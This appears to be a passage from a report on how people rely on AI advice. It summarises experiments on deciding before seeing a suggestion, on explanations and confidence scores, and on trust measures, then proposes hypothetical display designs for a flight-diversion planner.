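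The two studies used different tasks, and in the later one the AI made only four wrong predictions, the same four for every participant. A different four might have produced a smaller effect or none. Participants also had nothing to lose. Even so, with almost 300 participants, the later study is a serious counterexample to the idea that deciding first reliably protects people from bad advice.

In an experiment reported in *Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025), 108 people answered 20 questions about meals for people with diabetes, first alone and then with an AI's suggestion. Although they had all answered before seeing the suggestion, they abandoned 94 of their 203 initially correct answers (46%) when the AI was wrong.

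Participants then saw one of six kinds of support. Accuracy rose significantly in the group that saw the AI's confidence, but not in the group that had to consider questions the AI posed about its own suggestion, a more demanding way to make people think. The researchers suggest that the questions overloaded people. Each group had only 18 people, so this does not establish that confidence scores work better than questions. The researchers also did not report the effects separately for right and wrong advice.

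Trust questionnaires would have been a poor guide to how people relied on the AI. In Spillner and colleagues' study, reported trust correlated at 0.25 with how often people agreed with the AI, so it accounted for only about 6% of the variation. Among people who decided first, those who saw explanations reported more trust than those who did not (3.34 against 3.20 out of 5). Among people who saw the prediction at once, those who saw explanations reported less (3.09 against 3.25). Explanations had no detectable effect on how often people accepted wrong predictions in either case, but a designer who measured only trust might have adopted them in the first and dropped them in the second.

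### Designing for the 55% diversion

When a dispatcher doubts the airport the planner scored at 55%, the cause could be an error, information the dispatcher has not seen, a difference in aims, or a misleading number. Each calls for a different display. The table's suggestions are hypothetical, and none of these experiments tested them together.

| Cause of the surprise | Design that fits it | What the screen might show | Where it could fail |
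|---|---|---|---|
| The planner has made an error | Checkable evidence and specific limits | "Wind report is 50 minutes old" or "Few past landings with this type of aircraft" | The wind has changed and no report shows it yet |
| The dispatcher lacks information | Task context | The other crew's turbulence report, on the map beside the dispatcher's preferred airport | The dispatcher is too busy to look at the map |
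| The planner has a different aim | Counter-explanation | "This airport is 60 miles further away, and the planner does not consider airline services" | The drawback that matters is one the designers never thought of |
| The number is unclear | A labelled confidence score | "55% chance of landing at the first attempt, otherwise a go-around" | The label is clear but the estimate is badly calibrated |

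Pilots in NASA's experiment often looked for alternatives when the displayed chance of success was low. A second figure showing how thoroughly the planner had compared the runways might save dispatchers some of that searching. Someone would have to check this figure against past diversions, because an unchecked high score would make the planner's mistakes harder to catch.

Asking the dispatcher to name a preferred airport first could help when aims differ or a report is missing, because the planner could then compare that airport with its own choice. It could give a contrastive explanation, such as "Your airport is closer, but there is severe turbulence on the way." The question is meant to improve the planner's explanation. Given Spillner and colleagues' result, it should not be relied on to make the dispatcher more careful. Asking also takes time, so the planner should do it only when there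 is enough fuel to wait.

Choosing explanations according to the dispatcher's trust fits none of the four causes well. A dispatcher with low trust would see reasons in favour of the airport in every case, even when the wind report is out of date. Choosing them according to the facts of the case would be safer. An old report could trigger a prompt to check the wind, and a new turbulence warning could appear whether or not the dispatcher trusted the planner.

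A fair test would include recommendations that look wrong for each of the four reasons, in emergencies where the dispatcher is handling several aircraft. The researchers would record whether dispatchers rejected the airport with the outdated wind report and accepted the one that avoided the turbulence. A display that raised acceptance of both would have failed, even if dispatchers said they preferred it.
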